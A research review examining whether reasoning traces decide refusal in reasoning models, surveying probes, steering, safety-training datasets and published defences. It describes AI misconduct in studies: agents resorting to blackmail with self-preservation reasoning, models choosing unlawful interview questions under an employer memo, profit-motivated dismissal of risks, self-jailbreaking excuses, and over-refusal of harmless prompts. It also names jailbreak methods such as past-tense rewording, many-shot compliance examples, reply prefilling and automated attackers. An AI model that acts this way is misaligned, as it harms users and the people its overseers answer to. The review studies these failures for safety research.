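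In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further with later cuts. But a low average can hide a minority of prompts on which the decision could still go either way. An average of 0.2 could mean that a little under half of the cut-off traces split seven to one and the rest were unanimous, or that a fifth were evenly split and the rest were unanimous.

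The paper doesn't make clear whether the models resumed thinking after the cut or had to answer immediately. If they had to answer immediately, the test shows only that the start of the trace determines an immediate answer, which more thinking might still have changed. Ri and colleagues did force an answer at each cut in a related experiment. Most of the models tended to comply more as their thinking budget grew, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more, so some decisions do seem to change during the trace. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

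The test also can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the first fifth of the trace. Variation after the cut would be low whether the prompt or the opening sentences had fully determined the decision.

### Turning thinking on

Comparing each model with thinking on and off addresses this, because turning thinking off also removes the opening sentences. With 32 answers per prompt in each mode, the majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful.

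Thinking changed up to 30% of verdicts, which is too many to call rare. The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for advocates of deliberation. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to answer more harmful and harmless prompts alike, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so thinking changed how cautious the models were without making them better at telling the two apart.

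Majority verdicts are a coarse measure, because a prompt's verdict changes when refusals fall from 17 out of 32 to 16 but not when they fall from 32 to 17. Ri and colleagues therefore also counted every shift in the refusal rate and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

### Changes of stance within a trace

Traces often read as though the model is weighing both sides. To see whether this matters, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch between the two leanings.

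They then cut the trace just before and just after each change and sampled 100 answers from each version. Suppose 3 of the 100 answers are refusals when the trace is cut just before "but this could hurt someone", and 5 are refusals when it is cut just after. The change in tone would have had little effect on how often the model refuses.

Between 71% and 92% of the changes in stance had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Around three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a change did have a significant effect, it shifted the outcome toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time. Real deliberation therefore does occur in these models, with 9 to 19 significant changes per 100 traces.

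Two features of the method probably make deliberation look rarer than it is. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, so some of the changes that had no effect may be labelling errors. And with 100 answers on each side, a shift of less than about 14 points from an even split would usually not be statistically significant. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the finding, because so many of the changes came after the outcome was already fixed.

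### Decisions other than refusals

Early prediction also works for more ordinary choices. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call an outside tool, such as a weather service. A probe applied before the first thinking token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Its prediction matched that of a probe applied at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

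The researchers then steered the models by adding the difference between average "tool" and "no tool" activations. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices made with thinking on. The traces often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

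*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports a related result for simulated scenarios in which an agent can resort to blackmail. Repeatedly regenerating the text after a given point in the trace showed that sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, although a reader might naturally have taken them for the motive.

However, when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool on one benchmark, 62% of its choices reversed with thinking on and only 29% with thinking off. That gap should be smaller if the trace had no effect on the decision. The steering acted on every token the model wrote, so a long trace gave it more chances to take effect, but this could explain the gap only if the trace influenced the answer.

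### Experiments that change the trace

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a model's decision to comply or refuse depends on which reasoning trace it writes. They sampled five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They then compared the spread of all 25 scores for a prompt with the average spread among the five scores from the same trace.

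| Model | Average score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread, measured as the standard deviation, falls in every model once the trace is fixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as evidence that the trace influences the outcome.

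Part of the fall in standard deviation would occur even if the trace had no influence. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Grouping the scores by trace, five to a group, gives four groups with a standard deviation of 0 and one with 0.4. The average is 0.08, less than half the original figure. The falls for the first three models in the table are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold fall is too large to explain this way.

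Results from individual prompts are better evidence. R1-8B wrote five reasoning traces for one request about identity theft, then gave ten answers from each trace. All the answers from two of the traces complied fully, and all the answers from the other three refused. The prompt was the same each time, so something in the traces determined whether the model complied.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the trace where the outcome was settled. They took 32 prompts on which the trace was clearly decisive and regenerated the rest of the trace and the answer from successive points. In R1-8B, much of the variation disappeared early, often after one sentence. For the identity theft request, the compliance score averaged 0.98 over 15 attempts when the trace began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking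 the model how to do it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-7B, which learned from the same teacher model.

Both sentences mention the same crime, but the first treats it as a problem for the model to solve, while the second treats it as another person's request. Training on mathematics might be expected to encourage the first approach. The pattern has exceptions, since some openings that present the task as the model's own lead to refusal about as often as compliance.

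GPT-OSS-20B settled on a decision more gradually over the trace than R1-8B did. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models such as R1-8B may copy the form of deliberation without its function, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, including on safety rules. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

Steering experiments by Yang and colleagues measured how much the trace makes a refusal harder to reverse. Steering reversed 70% of R1-8B's refusals without the trace but only 39% with it, so the trace did more than report a finished decision.

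They didn't test the model with no trace and no steering, so some of the 70% could come from removing the trace alone. That seems unlikely, because Jiang and colleagues found the same model almost perfectly safe with an empty thinking block. A more serious concern is that the result comes from one model, R1-8B, which may depend on its trace more than most models do. When Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted refusal-related directions from the activations, R1-8B's compliance score on requests it normally refused rose to 0.89 with a direction taken from its traces, but only to 0.29 with one taken from the end of the prompt. In the other three models, the direction from the end of the prompt worked slightly better.

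Changing a single token can also have a large effect. In *First Token Matters*, a different team (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forced the trace to begin with a safety-related token such as "Safety". The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4% for R1-8B and from 49% to 20% for R1-7B. Without this change, the models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. This is strong evidence that the start of the trace can affect the outcome, but it reveals little about how the models normally decide, because they don't normally begin this way.

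### Whether the findings conflict

Predictable outcomes can still depend on the trace. Imagine 100 prompts, of which a model always refuses 35 and always answers 35. On the other 30, the trace decides, and it goes either way half the time. Now suppose a probe knows each prompt's refusal rate and nothing else. It ranks a refused case above an answered one unless both come from the 30 undecided prompts. That happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs, and the probe then has to guess:

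AUROC = 1 − 0.09/2 = 0.955

This value comes from a hypothetical case in which the trace decides the outcome on nearly a third of prompts, and it is about the highest that Ri and colleagues report for their main range. The spreads in Yamaguchi and colleagues' table suggest a smaller share for the two models that both teams tested. At most 21% of prompts could have been evenly split for Qwen3-8B, and at most 9% for GPT-OSS-20B. So for most prompts, these models reach much the same outcome whichever trace they write, though the trace decides the outcome for a minority.

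A model's decision may be perfectly predictable and still depend on the trace. Anyone who knows a pupil is good at long division can predict that she will get the right answer, but she still needs the working to get there. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model may likewise decide during the trace and still reach the same decision every time. R1-8B is probably an example. Its activations show the valley that Ri and colleagues found, with refusals and compliances well separated at the first thinking token. Yet in Jiang and colleagues' tests, which counted unsafe traces as well as unsafe answers, turning on its thinking cut its rate of safe responses by more than half.

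It is also unclear what the probe detects. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on reasoning puzzles at the point just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the candidate the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, barely above chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next few words. The first thinking token might likewise encode how the trace is about to open, and in R1-8B the opening can decide the outcome. This doesn't explain every early prediction, because on multiple-choice questions Han and colleagues could read Qwen3-8B's final answer well before the model had mentioned any option.

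Some prompts may need no deliberation, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. A model loses nothing by immediately refusing a plain request for bomb instructions. Ri and colleagues took their harmful prompts from benchmarks that are harder in the sense that models often get them wrong, which doesn't mean that models have conflicting inclinations about them. Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the harmful prompts, so it seems to have been consistently mistaken. Such a model needs to deliberate but has no internal conflict to prompt it.

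Thinking should matter most when the harm isn't apparent until the model has worked something out. In the long-context test described earlier, for example, a gpt-oss model had to assemble a harmful objective from scattered pieces, and it responded safely far more often at higher reasoning effort. In Ri and colleagues' prompts, the request mostly appears in one place, even if it is disguised, so their results may not extend to cases where the model has to piece the harm together.

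Ri and colleagues tested four models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and they note that much larger ones might behave differently. Thinking barely changed the rate of non-compliance in the four models compared in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which suggests that the effect can be small in frontier models too. However, an overall rate can stay level while individual decisions change in both directions. Ri and colleagues also tested only refusal and compliance, not deception, privacy or long conversations. An agent that has to notice a planted instruction halfway through a task can't decide how to respond before the task begins.

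Reasoning models do not always commit to a decision early. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to intervene or hold back. With thinking off, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything (AUROC 0.997). With thinking on, the probe did little better than one based on the text alone for most of the trace, then its AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end. The task was unrelated to safety, but the result shows that a model can be trained to form its decision while it reasons.

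## Whether safety training decides what reasoning does

When Ri and colleagues gave models larger thinking budgets, most of the open models complied more, but GPT-OSS-20B, the one model in the set that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, refused more. Perhaps thinking amplifies whatever a model has learned to do. A model trained to look for a relevant rule would use a longer trace to do that, while one trained only to solve problems would use it to find a way to answer. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies, because those that found benefits mostly tested OpenAI's safety-trained models, and those that found harm mostly tested open models after benign reasoning training.

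If this is right, turning thinking on should increase harmful answers before safety training and reduce them afterwards. Advocates of deliberative alignment also expect fewer wrongful refusals. If self-jailbreaking is the main problem, safety training should remove the model's justifications for complying or stop them from leading to harmful answers. If Ri and colleagues are right that the decision mostly precedes the visible reasoning, safety training should shift the model's initial inclination, and thinking should make little difference before or after training.

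### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach tested how much safety training it takes to restore safe behavior in s1.1-7B. They retrained it from the same Qwen model, mixing examples from STAR-1 into its reasoning data. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 harmful requests paired with reasoning that cites safety policies. Fifty of these examples were enough to cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of science and mathematics. The same method cut a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

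The repair also worked fairly well against attacks that weren't in the training. Putting requests in the past tense succeeded 16.8% of the time on the repaired Qwen model, down from 88.6%. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it succeeded 14.6% of the time, down from 92.1%. WildJailbreak's more varied jailbreaks still succeeded 19.7% of the time. More training examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much against these, since the Llama model's rate was 24.6% with fifty examples and 21.4% with all of STAR-1. Yong and Bach suggest adding adversarial prompts to the training.

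Fifty examples can't teach a model much about what is harmful, and these models could already recognise harm. The training seems to have changed what the model does with that knowledge, but not by correcting its reasoning. About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, where the model made an excuse to comply but refused anyway. Its internal compliance score was also lower than before. These results fit better with a change in the model's initial inclination, strong enough that an excuse no longer makes it comply, than with the idea that training redirects the reasoning.

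### Two datasets of safety reasoning

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, the larger of the two main public datasets. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful, and had R1-70B write five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one at random, which left 40,000 examples. R1-70B had no written rules to reason over. The filter also removed every prompt for which any response was judged unsafe, so the dataset has few of the cases where a student model most needs training.

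Safe responses to StrongREJECT rose modestly, from 36.4% to 53.4% for R1-7B and from 46.6% to 62.3% for R1-8B. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained the models on GPT-3.5's reasoning-free answers to the same prompts, the rates rose to 95.2% and 98.1%, but R1-7B's score on one coding test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, took the opposite approach, with few examples and explicit rules. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, and DeepSeek-R1, given the relevant policy, wrote its reasoning and answer to each instruction. GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and they cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from over-represented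 sources and categories. As in OpenAI's method, the finished examples leave out the policy text.

Training on STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses from 54% to 94% across five R1 models and lowered scores on reasoning tests by about one point. Wang and colleagues then deleted the reasoning from the examples and trained on the answers alone. The safe share fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8-billion one. Ordinary chat models, which don't think before answering, did slightly better when trained without the reasoning. So a reasoning model seems to need safety examples that include reasoning, which favours the amplification idea. But the need shrinks quickly with size, and at 8 billion parameters training on the answers alone produced most of the gain.

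Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, so a model could fit the training data by refusing everything. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered only 68.9% of the XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models of several sizes trained on STAR-1, a dataset of a thousand examples. After training, R1-1.5B answered 18.8% of harmful prompts and R1-32B answered 22.6%, but R1-1.5B wrongly refused 64.0% of XSTest's harmless questions and R1-32B only 9.6%. The same training made the small model indiscriminately cautious, while the large one was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training therefore can't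 be the only factor, because its effect depends on how capable the model is.

### Nine defences on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues also tested nine published defences on the hard prompts they had used for the undefended models.

Three of the defences add text while the model thinks. SafePath opens the reasoning trace with a sentence about putting safety first. PSR pauses every 32 tokens to have the model judge whether its text is harmful, and regenerates any passage judged harmful. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word. With each defence, Phi-4-Reasoning became more likely to refuse a harmless prompt (70% to 72%) than a harmful one (67% to 68%). These defences are meant to prompt deliberation, but they reduced changes of stance within the trace in 22 of 24 comparisons.

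The other six retrain the model. SafeKey adds an objective to STAR-1 for the sentence where a trace turns towards safety. R1-ACT teaches an explicit check for harm. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe traces. STAIR and RAPO also reward better safety reasoning, and RAPO tries to match the amount of analysis to the risk.

The raw rates are hard to judge by eye. Suppose a model gives each prompt an alarm score and refuses above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the model refuse more of everything, and the gap between its two refusal rates can widen even though its scores are no better than before. Signal detection theory has a measure that allows for this:

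d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the alarm scores for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages, and moving the cut-off doesn't change it. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The d′ columns below are calculated from Ri and colleagues' rates.

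| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: d′ | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.47 |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 | 71.0% | 19.4% | 0.31 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 | 54.6% | 46.7% | −0.03 |
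| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 0.83 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −0.30 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 0.15 |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful answers by 56 points. If the original model had only lowered its threshold for refusing until it refused 44.6% of harmless prompts, it would have refused about 62% of the harmful ones. ThinkSafe's version refused 69.1%. By this estimate, about 49 of the 56 points come from greater caution and the other 7 from a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

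Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly move models along the trade-off between the two errors. That holds for most of the table, but it understates what two of the methods achieved. ThinkSafe raised d′ on both of these models and on Phi-4-Reasoning, where it rose from 0.36 to 0.47. With RAPO, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 17.7% of harmful prompts, down from 70.6%, and refused 49.9% of harmless ones, up from 21.2%. Ri and colleagues present this as over-refusal, but d′ also rose from 0.26 to 0.93. RAPO did badly on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning, perhaps because it relies on the format of Qwen3's traces and Ri and colleagues had to adapt it.

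### Why borrowed reasoning can undo safety training

STAR-1 raised the share of harmful prompts that GPT-OSS-20B answered from 26.5% to 71.7%, while the model's wrongful refusals fell by two-thirds. The model seems to have lost much of its earlier safety training.

Fine-tuning on a trace raises the probability of each of its tokens. If the model gives a token probability p, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with p = 0.01 produces an update about ten times as large as one with p = 0.9. A model's own traces consist mostly of tokens to which it already gives high probability, so training on them changes it only slightly. DeepSeek-R1 reasons in a different style from GPT-OSS-20B, so training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate it causes many large changes that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to be safe while reasoning in its own style, so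 replacing that style can also remove the safe behavior learned with it. A weaker model such as R1-7B had little of this behavior to lose.

Ri and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, made the eventual decision harder to predict from the first thinking token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11 on average. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, left it about as predictable as before. They also reduced the number of stance changes that affected the answer, so their success doesn't come from more deliberation.

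The comparison is confounded because STAR-1 and SafeKey updated all the model's weights over several passes through the data, whereas ThinkSafe made a single pass with LoRA and added a loss term that kept the model close to the original. But R1-ACT also used LoRA, with outside traces, and still raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate of harmful answers to 54.6%, so updating all the weights can't be the only cause.

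*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which models of similar size but different families were trained on each other's traces. This sometimes improved safety but lowered reasoning performance in every pairing. To produce its safe traces, the method tells the model to refuse harmful prompts, then trains it on those traces. Simple instructions worked well wherever they appeared in the prompt, but instructions that asked for extra reasoning steps seemed to weaken the effect. We would not expect this if more deliberation made the examples better.

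### Deciding before the chain of thought

If the decision to refuse forms early, a developer could train that decision directly. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* proposes a four-step method called PreSafe, based on the finding that R1 models are much safer with thinking off.

1. The researchers send prompts to a safe model, such as the same reasoning model with thinking off, and record whether it refuses.
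2. They train a small text classifier to predict those decisions, then use it to give a refusal probability to a larger set of prompts.
3. They attach a temporary linear layer to the reasoning model, which has to predict that probability from the model's activations on the prompt, before any thinking.
4. They train the model to refuse harmful prompts immediately and to reason as usual on harmless ones, while the layer's errors also adjust the model's weights. Then they discard the layer.

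The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_align

where L_task covers the responses, L_align covers the early prediction, and λ sets the weight of the second. Across six models, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from between 26% and 67% to between 3% and 7%. On WildJailbreak it fell from between 51% and 64% to between 14% and 25%. Setting λ to zero shows how much the early prediction contributes. R1-7B's rate on WildJailbreak was then 53.6%, compared with 18.8% for the full method, so training on responses alone did little against jailbreaks.

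Wrongful refusals stayed between 7% and 14%. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate rose from 74.0% to 97.1% on harmful prompts and fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset, with nothing alarming in them, and refusing one in ten is a poor result for a product.

PreSafe trains the model to skip its reasoning on the same prompts where OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains it to reason. Its results strongly suggest that open models don't need to deliberate to refuse ordinary harmful requests. The approach looks less promising for a request in cipher, or one whose harm emerges only when the model combines several pieces, because the early activations may not yet show that the request is harmful.

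### Changing the structure of the reasoning

In and colleagues have the model make its safety decision at a fixed point in the reasoning trace. They argue that reasoning models learn from mathematics and code to restate a problem and then solve it. Asking a model to check for harm first did not stop it from following this routine. One small model noted that a sexist email would be unethical and illegal, then wrote it because the user had asked.

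Their method, AltTrain, trains models on traces with three parts. The first is a sentence from R1's original trace that restates the problem. GPT-4o writes the second, a sentence on whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the trace ends with a statement that no further consideration is needed. Otherwise, R1's original reasoning continues. The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, drawn at random from SafeChain. Since training on SafeChain itself barely made the models safer, the new structure must account for much of the difference, though the mix of prompts changed too.

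On average over six sets of harmful prompts, this training reduced the share that R1-8B answered from 83.5% to 4.8%, and the share that R1-7B answered from 82.2% to 14.3%. Scores on mathematics and code changed little. Removing the harm check roughly doubled R1-7B's harmful answers and tripled R1-8B's. Without the opening restatement, both models gave fewer harmful answers and R1-7B also refused fewer harmless questions, although R1-8B lost some reasoning ability. These results don't fully support In and colleagues' claim that every part of the structure is essential.

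The balance of the training data had an even larger effect. With no harmless examples among the thousand, R1-7B wrongly refused 84.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. With 500 harmless examples, it wrongly refused 2.0% but answered 73.4% of harmful prompts, nearly as many as before training. A developer can apparently set a model's caution at almost any level by changing the share of harmless examples, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of good reasoning.

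Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, by contrast, lowered both of R1-7B's error rates. Wrongful refusals fell from 31.6% to 2.4%, and harmful answers fell from 14.3% to 10.4%. A change in caution alone can't lower both rates, so this is good evidence that the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, XSTest is a fairly easy test of that ability. R1-ACT, an earlier method from the same group that also adds a harm check, did poorly on Ri and colleagues' harder prompts, though it trained only on harmful instructions. Models trained on the larger AltTrain dataset would need to be tested on those prompts before anyone could say that the problem is solved.

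The harm check is also a single sentence. In an efficiency test by In and colleagues, models trained this way averaged 69 tokens per query, so any improvement in judging harm didn't come from long reasoning.

### Crossing training with thinking

To show that safety training decides what reasoning does, researchers would have to vary both. They could take one base model and give one copy only benign reasoning training, a second copy the same plus safety reasoning, and a third the same plus bare refusals. They would then test every copy with thinking off, short and long, on harmful and harmless prompts that are hard to tell apart. The quantity of interest is

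[d′(safety-trained, long) − d′(safety-trained, short)] − [d′(untrained, long) − d′(untrained, short)]

If thinking usefully amplifies training, the first bracket is positive and the second is zero or negative. If it amplifies only caution, the safety-trained model refuses more requests of every kind as it thinks longer, but its d′ doesn't change. If the model decides before it reasons, both brackets are close to zero. The copy trained on bare refusals would show whether any benefit depends on learning to reason about safety or only on learning to refuse.

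None of the studies above tests every combination of safety training and amount of thinking. Yong and Bach varied the training but fixed the thinking at 500 tokens in their safety tests. Jiang and colleagues varied the thinking only on models without their safety training, and Ri and colleagues did so only on models without added defences. Ri and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B are therefore the closest to a test of how thinking affects a safety-trained model. In that model, more thinking increased both kinds of refusal.

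*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closest to varying both safety training and reasoning. It trained models from four families on refusals that contained a statement of refusal, a reason, or both, then tested them with and without the cue "Let's think step by step." Models trained on reasons alone answered many more of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and still rarely complied with harmful ones. The training decided the outcome here, and the cue made only small and inconsistent differences. But a one-line cue is a much weaker test of reasoning than a model trained to reason for thousands of tokens.

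Model size complicates any such experiment. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized ones safer, and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier again. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that thinking increased harmful answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, so the pattern may depend on the prompts or the grader. But if the direction of the effect can change twice within one model family, an experiment at a single size wouldn't settle the question.

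## Whether longer reasoning finds loopholes when rules are unclear or under pressure

Safety training can teach a model to look for the relevant rule, but the rule may be vague, or someone may be pushing the model to ignore it. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice when a rule clearly covers a request, but if the rule is open to interpretation, it could also turn up an interpretation that permits the request. Attackers can also use reasoning to find wording that fits that interpretation.

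### Requests that the policy doesn't clearly forbid

The near-zero attack success rates that Zaremba and colleagues reported came from tasks with one right answer. When they used two of the same attacks to seek harmful information, thinking gave little protection.

Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. It worked less than 5% of the time on the original requests, but up to 25% of the time when they reworded the requests in the past tense, a known way to get around refusals. Longer thinking didn't appear to help with the reworded requests.

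Even human graders reportedly struggle to agree on whether an answer about plagiarism is harmful. Suppose a student asks how to hand in someone else's essay without getting caught and, after a refusal, asks how students used to do it. An answer might mention essay-writing services and translated articles, which could be background for a teacher or a list of options for a cheat. A model that thinks longer about the second question can see both uses, but seeing them doesn't settle whether the policy forbids the answer.

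The other attack also used a language model that revises its attempts after each failure. The attacking model was given a forbidden request and could send the target any prompt that might produce relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target reasoned. In one published example, the forbidden request is about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines, and the attacking model instead requests an educational comparison of online privacy tools.

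Zaremba and colleagues don't count this as a failure of robustness. Their grader compared each answer with the original request, but the target model received only a rewritten version. OpenAI's policy allows an explanation of private messaging, but the grader could count one as a successful attack because it is relevant to the original request.

They are clearly right about the privacy example. A model that refused to compare privacy tools would fail many innocent users, and longer thinking cannot reveal an intention that the attacker has removed from the prompt. Two of their other results support the defence. Longer thinking helped against the forty human testers' attacks, which expert judges assessed using OpenAI's own policies. It also helped when the automated attacker tried to make the models break unambiguous rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The attacker was equally free to choose its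 words in that test, so the clarity of the rules probably made the difference.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the failures on past-tense requests. Zaremba and colleagues judged these requests ambiguous after looking at samples from a test where more thinking hadn't seemed to help. They don't report regrading the answers against the policy at each level of thinking, which would show how many supposedly successful attacks got answers the policy allowed. Without that check, almost any failure on these requests could be blamed on ambiguity.

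An attacker also doesn't care whether the policy permitted the answer. The student gets the same information about plagiarism whichever tense the question uses. A policy based on the user's apparent aim may allow the past-tense version, but one based on how much the answer would help a wrongdoer, such as OpenAI's later safe-completion policy, should treat both versions alike. Fixing the problem takes a better policy, which longer reasoning can't supply. This is consistent with the four conditions for a safe answer, and with Wu and colleagues' finding that refusal rates stayed flat when they sent open models harmful requests without explicit rules.

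### Pressure from an employer

A model may also break a rule it can identify because the company using it wants something else. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models follow US employment law when they choose job interview questions. The model picks 25 questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of these are unlawful under federal law, such as "Are you pregnant?", and nine lawyers audited the classification. Some prompts add a memo. In one, the hiring manager asks the model to look into candidates' home lives and health. Another states a company policy requiring the assessment to cover these topics.

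The violation rate is the share of chosen questions that are unlawful, not the share of interviews that break the law. Choosing at random would score 25%, and refusing the task scores zero. Without a memo, none of the 18 models scored above 6.6%. Under the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0% to 63.4%, far above chance. Human resources professionals rose from 1.2% to 11.6% on the same task.

Those tests ran with thinking off in every model that allowed it. Nghiem and colleagues then changed the thinking setting on three models and ran 100 trials per setting. The table shows the average share of questions that were unlawful.

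| Model | Memo | Thinking off | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hiring manager | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Company policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Hiring manager | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Company policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hiring manager | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Company policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

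Under the policy memo, going from no thinking to low effort raised the share by a median of 6 points for Gemini and 16 for Qwen. That is one or two more unlawful questions per interview for Gemini and four more for Qwen. Gemini's average rose by nearly 17 points, so a minority of trials must have changed a great deal. (Gemini's "off" setting only requests minimal reasoning, so it may have reasoned a little there too.)

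High effort was no worse than low effort for either model. This is weak evidence for Qwen, which wrote only 11% more reasoning tokens at high effort. Gemini wrote about twice as many at high effort as at low, and its share fell from 80.0% to 71.4%.

Sonnet's results are harder to interpret. Turning its thinking on also meant raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The low-effort and high-effort settings use the same temperature, though, and Sonnet's share still rose from 17.3% at low effort to 22.8% at high effort. Part of that rise comes from fewer refusals. Sonnet returned no questions in 10% of low-effort trials, compared with 4% of high-effort trials, and in some of the low-effort refusals it explained that the policy would break the law.

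Nghiem and colleagues conclude that thinking made Gemini and Qwen more willing to follow the memo's explicit instruction. Under the hiring manager's memo, which is a looser request, Gemini's average fell with thinking, though not consistently across trials. The prompt in these tests contained the memo but didn't mention the law, so a model that thought harder about its instructions would have found more reason to ask the unlawful questions.

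The models probably already knew the law. With thinking set to its minimum, a reminder naming the relevant laws cut Gemini's average violation rate across four kinds of memo from 36.9% to 1.2%, and for most models, pasting in the legal text added little. Nghiem and colleagues didn't test the reminder with different amounts of thinking. If thinking mainly helps a model apply whichever rule it is given, more thinking should reduce violations when the prompt includes the reminder.

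### A profit objective with the opposite result

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) studied a vaguer kind of pressure. Eight reasoning models reviewed company documents containing an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, a factory's safety incidents rise from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator notes that this is still below the threshold for alerting the board. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, but also warned it not to miss serious risks. These instructions raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%.

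Models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of the traces. With the profit objective, the share of traces in which they used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share in which they used such arguments to support alerting the board fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. This is what So calls motivated reasoning. Longer reasoning might make it worse, since the model would have more room for excuses.

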